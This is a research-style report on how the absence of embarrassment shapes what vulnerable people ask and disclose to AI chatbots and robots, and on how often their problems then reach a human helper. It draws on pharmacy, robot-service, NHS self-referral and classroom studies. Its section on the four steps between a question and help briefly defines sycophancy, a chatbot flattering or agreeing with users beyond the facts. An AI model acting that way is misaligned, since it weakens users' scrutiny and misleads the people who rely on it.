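# How the Absence of Embarrassment Affects Vulnerable People Who Rely on AI, and Who Notices

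## How embarrassment affects asking for help, and what changes with a machine

Embarrassment stops many people from asking for help with their health, money, schoolwork or relationships. An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT lets them ask without facing anyone. They may ask things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, but no other person hears the question. This matters most for vulnerable users, who are more likely than most people to be harmed by a bad answer or a missed warning sign because of age, illness, crisis, isolation or dependence on others.

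### The same question at a pharmacy and in a chat window

A man in Britain has trouble keeping an erection and wonders whether he can buy something for it. In 2017 the country's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), decided to let pharmacies sell Viagra Connect, a 50 mg sildenafil tablet, without a prescription. MHRA's *Public Assessment Report* (2017) sets out what the agency expected of the pharmacist. Erectile dysfunction can be a symptom of heart disease or diabetes, so a tablet that works might hide an illness that needs treatment. The pharmacist may therefore do several things that the man did not ask for:

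- ask whether he can walk briskly for 20 minutes or climb two flights of stairs without getting breathless, and whether he takes nitrates for angina, which can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure if he combines them with sildenafil;
- notice signs of untreated depression or heavy drinking, and raise the subject;
- disagree with him, refuse the sale and send him to a doctor;
- look up his medical summary or the pharmacy's record of his past prescriptions, and remember him the next time he comes in.

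A man who gets the tablets should also be told to see a doctor as soon as possible, and within six months. The MHRA counted it as a benefit of the change that men who avoid doctors would at least see a pharmacist.

At home, the man can type the same question into a chatbot. It can list the same causes, warn him about nitrates and ask about chest pain. But it has only the information he chooses to type. He can ignore its question and close the window, and nobody will wonder why he stopped replying. It also cannot keep the tablets from him if he has already ordered them from an unlicensed website. Some chatbots store details from earlier conversations, but this does not involve another person.

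*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, a content analysis from February 2026, found that chatbots often ended their answers on this delicate subject by advising the reader to consult a healthcare provider. ChatGPT and Claude occasionally closed with a question, such as an offer of more detail about side effects. An offer like that invites the user to ask again, whereas the pharmacist's question about the stairs brings out something the man had not thought to mention. However, the study was about a vaccine, and a chatbot may well ask more when someone describes a symptom.

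This example also assumes a good pharmacist with time to spare. The checklist for Viagra Connect is optional. Some people who opposed the change pointed out that pharmacies keep no record of such sales, and doubted that men would answer questions about their health truthfully. In support of that doubt, 53% of pharmacists in a survey reported by the trade journal Pharmacy Magazine said that discussing the product made some patients uncomfortable and less willing to disclose information. Many customers never have the conversation at all. In *An Exploratory Study of Over-the-Counter Medication Counseling Topics in Community Pharmacies*, 144 people chose medicines for hypothetical symptoms, and only 32 (22%) had a consultation with the pharmacist.

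A conversation at a pharmacy may also miss warning signs. For *Self-care counselling for gastrointestinal symptoms in community pharmacies* (2026), Daoud, Alhanouti and colleagues sent two pharmacy students to 50 pharmacies in Gothenburg, Sweden, to ask for advice about a father's heartburn and a mother's constipation. Both cases contained warning signs that called for a doctor, but the students mentioned them only when the counsellor asked. Of 100 counsellors, 90 asked at least one question about a warning sign and 24 sent the customer to a doctor straight away. None asked about weight loss, although a training article, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Case based learning haemorrhoids*, lists it among the questions a pharmacist may ask someone with piles. Some of the Swedish counsellors had no pharmacy degree, and none could see the patient. Even so, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is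 an ordinary pharmacy, where a serious symptom can easily pass without a referral.

### Embarrassment and its neighbours

Bartneck, Bleeker and colleagues (2010), in *The influence of robot anthropomorphism on the feelings of embarrassment*, follow the psychologist Rowland Miller, who traced embarrassment to the expectation that others will evaluate us badly. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, describe a threat to a person's social identity, the satisfactory self-image that people try to keep up. Anticipated embarrassment is the expectation of feeling judged or exposed if one asks or admits something. It can keep a man from going to the pharmacist at all, so the pharmacist never learns that he needed help. Bartneck and colleagues cite a study by Harris in which 57% of participants said that fear of embarrassment had kept them from seeking medical care for complaints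 they believed to be serious.

Stigma is the discredit that a society attaches to a group or to a condition, such as schizophrenia or HIV. It exists whether or not anyone feels embarrassed, and people can lose a job or a marriage because of it. Fear of judgement is broader than embarrassment. A mother who asks a nurse how long she can leave her baby crying may fear that the nurse will think she is a bad parent, even if she doesn't find the question embarrassing. Burden avoidance means keeping a problem from others to avoid worrying or troubling them, and it can occur without any fear of judgement. A widower may hide his loneliness from his daughter even if he is sure she would be kind about it.

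These motives call for different remedies. A chatbot helps with embarrassment because it has no face to watch for a reaction. Stigma depends on what other people find out, so a leaked chat can do as much damage as an overheard conversation. Someone who worries about being a burden might be happy to talk to a paid counsellor, since that is the counsellor's job, but the embarrassed man may find a professional across a desk the hardest person to tell.

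Social friction is the discomfort, effort and possible disagreement involved in dealing with another person. Some of it is useful, as when a friend objects to a bad plan. Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information, especially sensitive information. Joinson and Paine, in *Self-disclosure, Privacy and the Internet*, emphasize that it turns something previously unknown into shared knowledge. Impression management means shaping what one says to look good, as when a patient tells his doctor he has half as many drinks as he really does.

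### Four steps between a question and help

Someone with an embarrassing problem goes through four steps, and a machine can change what happens at each of them.

1. Deciding whom to ask. The choice includes asking nobody, and anticipated embarrassment does most of its work here.
2. Disclosing. The person decides how much to tell. An answer to half the facts can be correct and still dangerous, for example if the man leaves out his angina tablets.
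3. Judging the answer. Scrutiny is the user's own checking of an answer before believing it or acting on it. It has to do more work if the system shows sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Reliance means acting on AI answers or depending on AI support, wisely or not.
4. Reaching a person afterwards, or not reaching one. Oversight is any way in which a person other than the user can notice a problem, question the user or step in. A handoff moves the user from the AI system to a person, by referral, notification or direct connection.

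At the pharmacy, these steps happen almost together. Once the man has decided to ask the pharmacist, he has already reached a person who can doubt what he says and correct what he believes. With a chatbot, he can take some of the steps without the others. He may ask sooner and tell more, but accept the answer too readily and never speak to anyone. A study that measures only how much people disclose will count that as a success.

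### Help as a threat to self-esteem

Psychologists were asking why people refuse help well before chatbots existed. Shell and Eisenberg, in *A developmental model of recipients' reactions to aid* (1992), call the threat-to-self-esteem model the dominant framework in the field. The model starts from the premise that receiving help implies a person could not manage alone.

Some early experiments showed that how help affects recipients' view of themselves depends on who gives it. In *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient*, Fisher and Nadler gave some participants aid and others none, and varied whether the potential donor was similar to them. Aid from a similar person lowered participants' self-esteem and self-confidence in that situation, while aid from a dissimilar person raised their self-esteem. This is probably because people compare themselves with the donor, and needing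 help is harder to excuse when someone similar didn't need it. In *Effect of donor resources on recipient self esteem and self help* (1976), they varied the donor's resources. People who received aid from a donor with ample resources saw themselves less positively than people who got no aid from such a donor, and tended to make more effort to help themselves afterwards. When the donor had few resources, recipients saw themselves more positively and did less to help themselves.

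Neither experiment involved a computer. If the model applies to computers, people should prefer a machine when a question would expose a weakness, because the machine is not a peer who coped without help. But a chatbot that knows far more than its user resembles a donor with ample resources, and the 1976 result suggests that its help should feel uncomfortable unless people do not compare themselves with machines. If discomfort at receiving help is part of what pushes people to do things for themselves, comfortable help may give them less reason to check the answer or to learn.

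*Can We Chat Privately?* (Moore, Sanders and Looby, 2023) describes two 1988 studies by Karabenick and Knapp that fit the model. In one, students who struggled most with their work were less likely to seek help than students who struggled moderately. In the other, students chose between help from a person and help from a computer, and the computer's privacy could increase help-seeking when failure was likely.

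### Missing cues and online disinhibition

Other research looks at the medium people use to communicate. A screen lacks social context cues such as a raised eyebrow or a white coat. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, set out the argument that people without such cues feel safe, are less anxious about being evaluated and care less about looking good.

The argument makes testable predictions. People should open up more to a computer than to a face-to-face interviewer, but the gap between a computer and a paper form should be smaller, since paper also has few social cues. The effect should be larger for sensitive questions, for people who use the computer alone, and for patients and prisoners, whose lives depend heavily on other people's decisions. Weisband and Kiesler also considered another explanation, that people are frank with computers because they do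 not understand the risks. If so, people should become less frank as the population gets used to the technology.

Joinson (1999) reports a 1984 view from Kiesler and colleagues that anonymity, absorption in the task and fewer social cues may together weaken people's sense of themselves as individuals, which would bring hostility and poor self-control along with candour. Joinson later argued nearly the opposite, that people who type unseen become more aware of their own thoughts and worry less about having to account for them. If he is right, someone who confides in a chatbot at two in the morning may be thinking more clearly than he would in front of a doctor, rather than letting things slip as the older view implies.

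Online disinhibition is the general name for this loosening of restraint when people communicate through a screen. Joinson and Paine review explanations that stress anonymity, reduced social presence and reduced accountability, and they describe an experiment that supports them. People who discussed a topic by typing disclosed more than people who met face to face. When a video link was added, disclosure fell back to about the face-to-face level, so the effect depended on people not being seen while they typed.

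Distrust can also cancel this effect. Joinson and Paine cite a 1999 survey in which almost 95% of internet users had declined to give a website personal information it requested, and over 40% had given false details about themselves. People who tell a stranger online about their troubles may refuse to give a shop their date of birth because they fear what an organisation might do with the information. The same fear may apply to a chatbot, since it too belongs to an organisation.

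Moore and colleagues surveyed 532 students at a university in the southern United States about live chat with the library, where a librarian types the answers. Each extra point on a five-point scale of anxiety about seeking information was associated with 51% higher odds of a stronger intention to use the chat, after the researchers allowed for privacy concerns. Each extra point of concern about privacy was associated with 29% lower odds, and more anxious students tended to be more concerned about privacy. The survey recorded intentions at a single time, so it cannot show what the students went on to do. Still, it suggests that a promise of privacy matters most to people whom embarrassment keeps from asking for help.

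### The impartial machine

The theories about cues apply to any conversation through a screen, including one with a doctor, while the idea of the impartial machine concerns what people believe about the machine itself. Weisband and Kiesler trace this idea to the first uses of computers for communication. It holds that people might tell a machine embarrassing things because they do not fear that it will think badly of them. Its current form is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume machines are more objective, precise and secure than humans.

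Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, call the resulting state machine-mediated disinhibition. In their account, people drop their restraint because a machine cannot judge them morally. The two explanations therefore predict different results. People should tell a doctor in a chat window as much as they tell a chatbot if the screen makes them more open, but should tell the chatbot more if the cause is their belief about machines.

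Alsaad and colleagues tried this with 373 people from an online research panel. All of them imagined a mental health consultation that ended with the question whether they ever saw or heard things that others did not. The other party was a doctor in person, a doctor in a chat or a chatbot carrying a clear AI label, and the wording was the same each time. The chatbot produced no extra disinhibition. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor in the chat and 3.85 with the chatbot. Between the first and the last of these the effect size d was 0.59. (Effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores; about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

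The researchers suggest that in a serious medical matter, a lack of trust in a chatbot outweighs any relief at not being judged. But participants were imagining a symptom that most of them did not have, so most had nothing to be ashamed of. Many of those who saw the doctor's chat also seem to have thought he was a machine. They rated their agreement with that description at 5.12 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group. The comparison between an on-screen doctor and a chatbot is therefore weak. The clearer result is that people preferred to imagine telling a doctor in the room.

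Research on robots in shops and clinics suggests that people may feel less embarrassed with a machine because they think it is less able to judge them. The third of three studies in *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters* found that people expected to feel less embarrassed with robots than with human staff because they saw robots as having less agency, which includes the ability to make moral or social judgements. Whether people thought the robot had feelings did not explain the difference. This suggests that a chatbot could sound sympathetic without embarrassing its users, as long as they do not think it is forming an opinion of them. A researcher in the field, writing for the World Economic Forum (2021), adds that many people would still value a human pharmacist's help in some cases.

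Believing that a machine is impartial could cause problems later. A person who confides in a machine because it seems objective may also trust its answers for the same reason. If so, the people who disclose more to it would likely also question it less, and they would be the ones with the most sensitive problems.

### Computers as social actors

The main rival theory holds that people don't keep machines in a separate category, but respond to a computer socially as soon as it gives them some reason to, even if they know what it is. Holthöwer and van Doorn use the term automated social presence for the degree to which a technology makes people feel that another social being is there. They expect a more human-like robot to create more of this presence and so make people feel more judged, in which case embarrassment should return.

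Bartneck and colleagues put 44 Dutch students, one at a time, through a medical check that an automated system appeared to run. It tested their eyes, asked them to undress for the scales and then asked them to take their temperature with a rectal thermometer. The system was either a box of electronics with loudspeakers or a small robot with a face, which either stayed still and gave curt commands or moved its features and spoke in full sentences. On a seven-point scale, average embarrassment was 2.22 with the box, 3.16 with the still robot and 2.77 with the lively one. Students were more embarrassed with a robot that had a face, as the social-actor theory predicts, but lifelike behaviour did not add to their embarrassment. The groups were small and mostly young men, and there was no human nurse for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether any of the machines was less embarrassing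 than a person.

The effect may also depend on the user. In *When do humanlike virtual assistants help or hinder online*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the marketing researcher Sara Kim describes two studies of computerised helpers in online learning. Learners who believed that intelligence is fixed worried about appearing incompetent, and they asked for less help when the helper had human-like features, even when this meant doing worse. Learners who believed that ability can grow were less affected. This connects the social-actor theory to the older work on self-esteem, because a helper that seems human can threaten a person's self-esteem as a human helper would.

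The disagreement has practical consequences for current chatbots, many of which can speak aloud, address users by name and refer back to what they said last week. If the social-actor theory is right, each of these features brings back some of the embarrassment that plain text removed. If people are less embarrassed because they believe machines cannot judge them, the features should do little harm until users start to suspect that the system has an opinion of them. The theory of missing cues implies something closer to the social-actor prediction, since a voice and a face are cues. None of this settles whether people hold back merely because a person is in the room or merely because they believe a person is observing their answers. Experimenters can test the effect of belief by telling some participants that a human is controlling the system.

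### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a chatbot could help more people while fewer serious problems reach a human helper. Suppose that 1,000 people have a health question. 600 feel no embarrassment about it, 250 feel some but would still ask a person, and 150 feel so much that they would never ask a person. Serious problems affect 4% of the first two groups and 20% of the last. The 20% is a guess, set higher because the worst-off of Karabenick and Knapp's students asked for help least.

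When there is no chatbot to ask, pharmacists and doctors learn of 34 of the 64 serious cases. Now suppose the 400 embarrassed people use a chatbot and the other 600 keep asking a person.

| Embarrassment | People | Serious cases | Heard by a person, no chatbot | Heard by a person, with chatbot | Answered by chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Some | 250 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
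| Enough never to ask a person | 150 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64 | 34 | 24 | 40 |

All 64 serious cases now get some kind of answer, including 30 that would otherwise have got none. But a person hears only 24 of them, 10 fewer than before. To bring that number back to 34, the chatbot must pass 10 of its 40 serious cases, or 25%, to a person.

The result rests on these assumptions:

- everyone in the middle group switches to the chatbot and asks nobody else;
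- nobody in the unembarrassed group switches;
- all 150 people in the last group use the chatbot and tell it enough to reveal the problem;
- a handoff counts only if the user actually reaches a person;
- hearing a case means learning of it, which, as the Gothenburg pharmacies show, is some way short of recognising it as serious.

The share of serious cases that the chatbot must hand on is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number it draws away from people and *b* is the number that nobody would have heard about otherwise. If a quarter of the unembarrassed group also switches because the chatbot is quicker, *a* rises from 10 to 16 and the share rises to 35%. The 20% rate of serious cases in the last group matters even more. If those 150 people were no sicker than everyone else, *b* would be 6 instead of 30, and the chatbot would have to hand on 10 of 16 cases, or 63%.

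The calculation also assumes that every user is equally willing to follow the chatbot's referrals, which is optimistic. The last group consists of 150 people who would never ask a person. If they ignore every referral, the chatbot can restore the old number only by referring all 10 serious cases from the middle group.

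## Experiments on when people choose a machine over a person

If people avoid asking for help because they expect to be embarrassed, they should prefer a machine for embarrassing requests and a person for other requests. Holthöwer and van Doorn tested this prediction in five experiments with service robots.

### Five experiments with service robots

The first experiment tested 98 students in a laboratory. About half saw a chlamydia self-test, a sex toy and haemorrhoid cream, and had to collect a free sample of the product they found most embarrassing. The others saw a COVID-19 self-test, a massage ball and hand cream, and had to collect a free sample of the one they found least embarrassing. Students chose between a room with a robot and a room with a human assistant, and they would have to name the product in either one. Among students with an embarrassing product, 75% chose the robot, compared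 with 32% of the others. Both rooms offered the same samples and no advice, so students lost nothing by avoiding the human.

In the second experiment, 11,815 Facebook users in Britain saw one of four advertisements for an online chat about body fat. The adviser was either a robot or a human, and the stated purpose was either to prevent obesity or to assess fitness and diet. When the advertisement mentioned obesity, 1.26% of users clicked on the robot version and 0.74% on the human one. For fitness the figures were 0.93% and 0.73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The users were browsing Facebook as usual, which makes the result more realistic than a questionnaire. But if the four groups were of similar size, the obesity advertisements received only about 37 clicks for the robot and 22 for the human. The robot version also had a slightly higher click rate for fitness, and with so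 few clicks it is hard to tell whether embarrassment widened the gap.

In the third experiment, 380 people recruited online imagined that a restaurant host had turned them away, either because they had forgotten to book or because the restaurant was full. The host was either a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to eat at another restaurant with the same owners. Those who imagined forgetting to book averaged 3.77 with the robot and 3.50 with the person, so they were a little less inclined to avoid the company when a robot had reminded them of their mistake. When the restaurant was full, the type of host made no clear difference. The result is weak evidence on whether people take a correction better from a machine, because participants were judging an alternative offer and nobody asked them to change their minds.

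The fourth experiment measured how judged people felt. Its 407 participants imagined collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy staffed by the robot Pepper or by a person, and rated how likely they were to get the medicine there instead of at another pharmacy. When the antibiotics were for a sexually transmitted disease, the average rating was higher for the robot (5.48) than for the person (5.15). For an ear infection, it was lower for the robot (5.24) than for the person (5.94). Participants who imagined having the sexually transmitted disease also felt much less judged by the robot (2.77) than by the person (4.10), while those who imagined an ear infection felt about equally unjudged by either. For the sexually transmitted disease, whether the pharmacy had a robot or a person accounted for roughly 11% of the variation in feeling judged but only 1% of the variation in where people meant to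 go.

In the fifth experiment, 703 people imagined making the same two purchases from either a machine-like robot or a lifelike one called Jia Jia. Those buying medicine for the sexually transmitted disease felt more judged by the lifelike robot (2.87 versus 2.34) and were less inclined to buy from it (5.15 versus 5.56). This agrees with the social-actor theory, though embarrassment's effect on the gap in buying intentions was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.098).

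Holthöwer and van Doorn summarize three more experiments. In one, 61% of participants took an embarrassing product when the provider was a robot and 38% when it was a human. In another, the machine-like robot scored 6.03, the human 5.75 and the lifelike robot 5.58, so the advantage over a human disappeared once the robot looked human enough.

### Why embarrassment is the likely cause

People might choose a robot because it is new or because they expect it to be quick. To account for this, Holthöwer and van Doorn varied how embarrassing the request was and kept the robot the same. Novelty should attract someone with an ear infection as much as someone with a sexual disease. In the pharmacy experiment, the robot was 0.70 points behind the human for the ear infection and 0.33 points ahead for the sexual disease, so the embarrassing request produced a shift of 1.03 points. Most of that shift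 cancelled people's usual preference for a human, and the robot ended with only a small lead.

However, a sexual disease also carries more stigma than an ear infection, and people may think it more urgent to treat. In the fifth experiment, participants were more eager overall to get the medicine for the sexual disease, perhaps because they thought a home remedy would work for an ear infection. The ratings of feeling judged are the best evidence that embarrassment mattered more than urgency. But the researchers measured that feeling without directly manipulating it, so a general wish for secrecy could have affected both the feeling and the choice.

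### Chatbots and embarrassing purchases

The marketing researchers Jianna Jin, Jesse Walker and Rebecca Walker Reczek studied the same question in online shops, where no member of staff sees the customer anyway. Grabmeier (2024), in *When consumers would prefer a chatbot over a person*, describes an experiment in which 386 undergraduates imagined buying medicine from one of two online drugstores. When the medicine was for hay fever, 91% chose the store with human agents, but when it was for diarrhoea, 81% chose the store with chatbots. The swing was much bigger than in the robot pharmacy, but the two results are hard to compare because when people must pick one of two otherwise identical shops, even a faint preference counts as a full choice.

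Another of their experiments, described in *Why would shoppers prefer chatbots to humans?* (Dolan, 2024), used a working chatbot. The 595 participants had all said they wanted their skin to make a good impression, and they answered questions from an agent for a skincare brand. The researchers told some that the agent was a chatbot and others that it was a customer service representative. Of those who thought it was a chatbot, 62% gave an email address to get a free sample, compared with 38% of those who thought it was a person. This time people disclosed real information, although an email address is a small disclosure.

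A human manner also reduced the benefit in an experiment with 1,501 people. When participants imagined buying diarrhoea medicine, they were more willing to deal with either of two labelled chatbots than with a human. The advantage was smaller for the chatbot with a cartoon face, which told customers how excited it was to see them, than for the one with a plain speech bubble. The researchers changed the face and the wording together, so it's unclear which reduced the advantage.

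Dolan reports an experiment in which 403 people imagined buying a personal lubricant without being told whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person. Those most worried about the impression they made were the most likely to assume it was a person. In a second experiment, 795 women assumed they were talking to a person more often when the product was lubricant than when it was body lotion. Jin's explanation is that people prepare for the worst case (Roddel, 2025, *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying ‘embarrassing’ products online*). If she is right, a very human-sounding chatbot will put off easily embarrassed people unless it makes clear that it is a chatbot.

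Later evidence from outside shopping is consistent with this. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) describes people who got stuck on a task and put off asking a person for help, some for more than three minutes, while showing clear signs of stress. Twenty participants felt comfortable seeking help from a robot, and eight from a human. These figures measure comfort, and people do not always ask the helper they feel most comfortable with.

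The preference for machines also has a limit. Alsaad and colleagues found that people were more willing to tell a doctor in the room than a chatbot about a symptom of serious mental illness. Choosing the chatbot meant giving up a doctor's judgement, whereas a shopper who avoids the sales assistant still gets the same medicine. Embarrassment may well decide which source of help people choose when both seem equally good, but matter much less when one is plainly better.

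### A chatbot that led to human care

In England, people with depression or anxiety can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a publicly funded service, without going through a family doctor. Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Medicine*, studied a chatbot called Limbic that handles these self-referrals. According to an independent review of the study, The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, visitors to the service's website answer the chatbot's questions, including standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety. Their answers go into a referral record, which a clinician then uses for the assessment.

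The study covered 129,400 patients at 28 services. The researchers matched the fourteen services that introduced the chatbot with fourteen that used an online form and had similar referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times. They compared the three months before the launch with the three months after it.

| Referrals | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 30,690 to 36,070 (+17.5%) | 30,425 to 32,240 (+6%) |
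| Asian and Asian British patients | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British patients | +40% | +4% |
| Nonbinary patients | +179% | −5% |

The published figure for the overall rise is 15%, which matches the increase as a share of the later total. If the chatbot services had grown only as fast as the others, they would have received about 3,500 fewer referrals. The number of nonbinary patients rose by 179%, but it may have been small to begin with. Waiting times did not change significantly compared with the other services, and the chatbot did not appear to reduce the number of clinical assessments.

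This is the main counterexample to the idea that less social friction means less oversight, because more people saw a clinician when they dealt with a machine first. But the conversation was meant to hand people over to a clinician, and the chatbot's users had already come to a therapy service's website. Neither is true of a general chatbot that someone at home asks about low mood. Limbic passes on nearly everyone who completes the conversation, far more than the 25% needed in the previous section's invented example.

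It is less certain that relief from embarrassment caused the rise. The comparison services used an online form, which also involves no person, so if the absence of a person fully explained the rise, both groups of services should have benefited. The chatbot may have been easier to use, or its friendly replies may have encouraged people to finish. In a separate randomised study, people rated the chatbot above both a standard web form and an interactive chatbot without AI, though they were only imagining that they needed therapy. Services that adopt new software may also be doing more to reach new patients. Three months is too short to tell whether the rise lasted.

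The patients' comments suggest that different groups had different reasons. Habicht and colleagues sorted 42,332 comments into nine themes with the help of a language-processing program. Patients from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than men and women did, which fits the embarrassment explanation. Asian and Black patients more often said that the process had made them realise they needed treatment. The Mental Elf doubts how much these comments can reveal, since they averaged only 51 characters.

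Later interviews in North West England support part of this account. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender minority patients said they preferred self-referral because it let them stay anonymous and avoid judgement. But they were describing self-referral in general, so their accounts don't confirm the chatbot's effect. Self-referral also hasn't helped every group. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that many ethnic minority groups in South London were less likely than White British patients to refer themselves. (IAPT is now called NHS Talking Therapies.) A chatbot might help close that gap, but it would have to do more than spare people a conversation with their doctor.

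Habicht and colleagues developed the tool they tested. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, they describe it as improving access, particularly for minority groups. Wigmore, writing for City St George's, University of London, describes Jacqueline Sin's commentary on the study. Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, called for more research on whether better access leads to good treatment and results for everyone, which referral counts cannot show.

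### Students who would rather not ask a teacher

Students may ask a chatbot instead of a teacher or a classmate to avoid looking ignorant or to avoid burdening people. Computing students interviewed for *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024) described both reasons. One still felt judged when asking people they knew. Another liked ChatGPT because they didn't have to burden classmates. A third said he felt bad about repeatedly asking the same friend, and tried to receive about as much help as he gave.

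In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 programming students two tutoring sessions by text, one with a supposed human and one with a supposed AI. The same human tutor wrote the replies in both, so only the label differed. Five students said they felt more pressure or anxiety with the supposed human. One of them did not want to overwhelm a person with questions and was more comfortable sending the AI several messages at once. But the pressure could also be useful, as it was for another student who tried harder because they thought a person was there.

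Students rated how connected they felt to the tutor at a median of 19 out of 24 for the human and 16 for the AI, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Ratings of competence were the same. Several students thought the human tutor sounded like an AI, which may have hidden a larger effect. All the students had agreed to be tutored, so the study probably missed those most afraid to ask for help.

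Some universities are building chatbots for those students. Gray and Hobbs (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, tested a chatbot called Beacon, which answers questions from a course's own teaching materials. Fifteen students at a British university used it for six set tasks and considered it a useful place to ask before going to a lecturer. The researchers report that 62.5% of students sometimes avoided asking for help they needed, which is impossible if all fifteen answered the question. More importantly, opinions collected after set tasks cannot show whether anyone later went to a lecturer with a harder question.

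Office-hour records come closer to answering that. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) reports attendance and forum activity for a large computing course, and the following averages are calculated from those figures.

| Semester | Students | Forum posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.9 | not available |
| Fall 2023 | 619 | 2.0 | not available |
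| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Fall 2024 | 597 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Fall 2025 | 442 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Both measures fell sharply, but the course did not permit chatbots until the fall of 2025, and visits rose that semester. Students may have been using chatbots without permission before then, and the course also began to allow retakes that same semester. Without a comparison group, the figures are not enough to separate these causes or to show that embarrassment was one of them.

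Teachers elsewhere have noticed a similar decline. Six computing instructors interviewed for *To Police or to Guide* (2026) reported fewer visits to office hours, and one added that more students were arriving with code they could not explain. Another suspected that some students stay away because they no longer know what to ask. In the course chatbot trial *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), six professors (24%) described changes in human support, and one reported far fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits to office hours. Questions about deadlines are hardly embarrassing, so convenience probably explains some of this decline. A lecturer may lose little when a chatbot answers those questions, but a student who asks in person can also mention that she doesn't understand the material.

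*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly with control communities. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly posts in the first group rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the controls. The uncertainty range includes no change but excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. Reddit users can post under invented names, so they risked less embarrassment than a student in a seminar, and the result may not apply in places where people know each other.

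Using AI can also make it harder to ask a person for help. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using a language model for work tasks lowered people's intention to ask colleagues for help. The workers' comments suggest one reason is that asking may mean admitting they used AI as well as that they are stuck. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports a similar worry among students interviewed about how AI had changed the way they help each other. One recalled a seminar that allowed AI but where people avoided it for fear that others would look down on them or think they were cheating. Someone who turns to a chatbot to avoid embarrassment may therefore face more of it if the chatbot fails and they have to ask a person.

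### Small purchases and imagined choices

Most experiments on embarrassment asked people to imagine a purchase. When the choices were real, they involved a free sample, a click or an email address. A person who asks a chatbot about a lump instead of a doctor may miss a physical examination, which is a much greater loss than going without a shop assistant.

The machines were also simpler than current chatbots. Many of Holthöwer and van Doorn's participants saw a robot only in a photograph, and all were meeting it for the first time. Jin's skincare chatbot asked users a series of questions rather than holding an open conversation over weeks. Embarrassment might fade further as people get used to a chatbot, or return as they come to feel that it knows them.

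The participants were mostly students and members of online panels. In Holthöwer and van Doorn's three online experiments, the average age was between 25 and 28. The patients in the Talking Therapies study were much more like the vulnerable users this report is about, but that study counted referrals and did not follow individuals to find out what they would have done without the chatbot.

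## Experiments on what people tell a computer or a chatbot

People who choose a machine do not necessarily tell it more than they would tell a person. Studies since at least 1969 have produced conflicting results, mostly because they compared different things.

### Computer forms

In a meta-analysis, Weisband and Kiesler averaged the results of 39 experiments, published between 1969 and 1994, that compared people's answers to personal questions on a computer with answers on paper or to an interviewer. People disclosed more on the computer, with an average effect size d of 0.33. But results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, and the average fell to 0.21 when the researchers left out the six most extreme experiments.

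Most of the benefit came from removing the interviewer, as the theory of missing cues predicts. The effect was 0.62 when the alternative was a face-to-face interview and 0.20 when it was a paper form. If the scores follow a bell curve and computer users are randomly paired with people who faced an interviewer, the computer user will have disclosed more in about 67 of 100 pairs. The figure is about 56 when the comparison is with paper, and 50 would mean no difference.

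The effect was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16). Weisband and Kiesler counted a measure as sensitive if it asked about topics people don't normally discuss with casual acquaintances, such as drug use or a criminal record. The gap between the two kinds of question fits the embarrassment explanation, because a general liking for computers should have affected both about equally. People who were alone at the computer seemed to disclose more than those with company (0.26 compared with 0.15), but the evidence for that difference was weak.

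As Weisband and Kiesler had predicted, medical and psychiatric patients showed a larger effect than students (0.29) or other adults (0.16). A psychiatric patient who tells a nurse that he has stopped taking his tablets may expect a longer stay in hospital, while a student who admits to skipping lectures risks little. Answering on a computer does not remove the patient's risk if staff read his answers afterwards, so the computer may have made patients feel they had more privacy than they did. The effect may also have been larger because the patients were probably poorer, less familiar with computers and more experienced with traditional tests than the other participants.

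The effect shrank over the years, though not steadily. It averaged 0.63 in experiments published up to 1982, 0.28 from 1983 to 1986 and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, and was lower again from 1992 to 1994. Later researchers asked fewer sensitive questions, but the decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive measures or only at patients. Students knew computers better than other adults did but didn't show a smaller effect, which counts against the explanation that people had learned it was risky to type secrets into a computer.

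The forms had also changed. Early programs often didn't let people go back and edit an answer, so some of the extra disclosure may have been slips that people would have deleted if they could. Later forms looked more like paper tests, which may have reminded people that someone would assess them.

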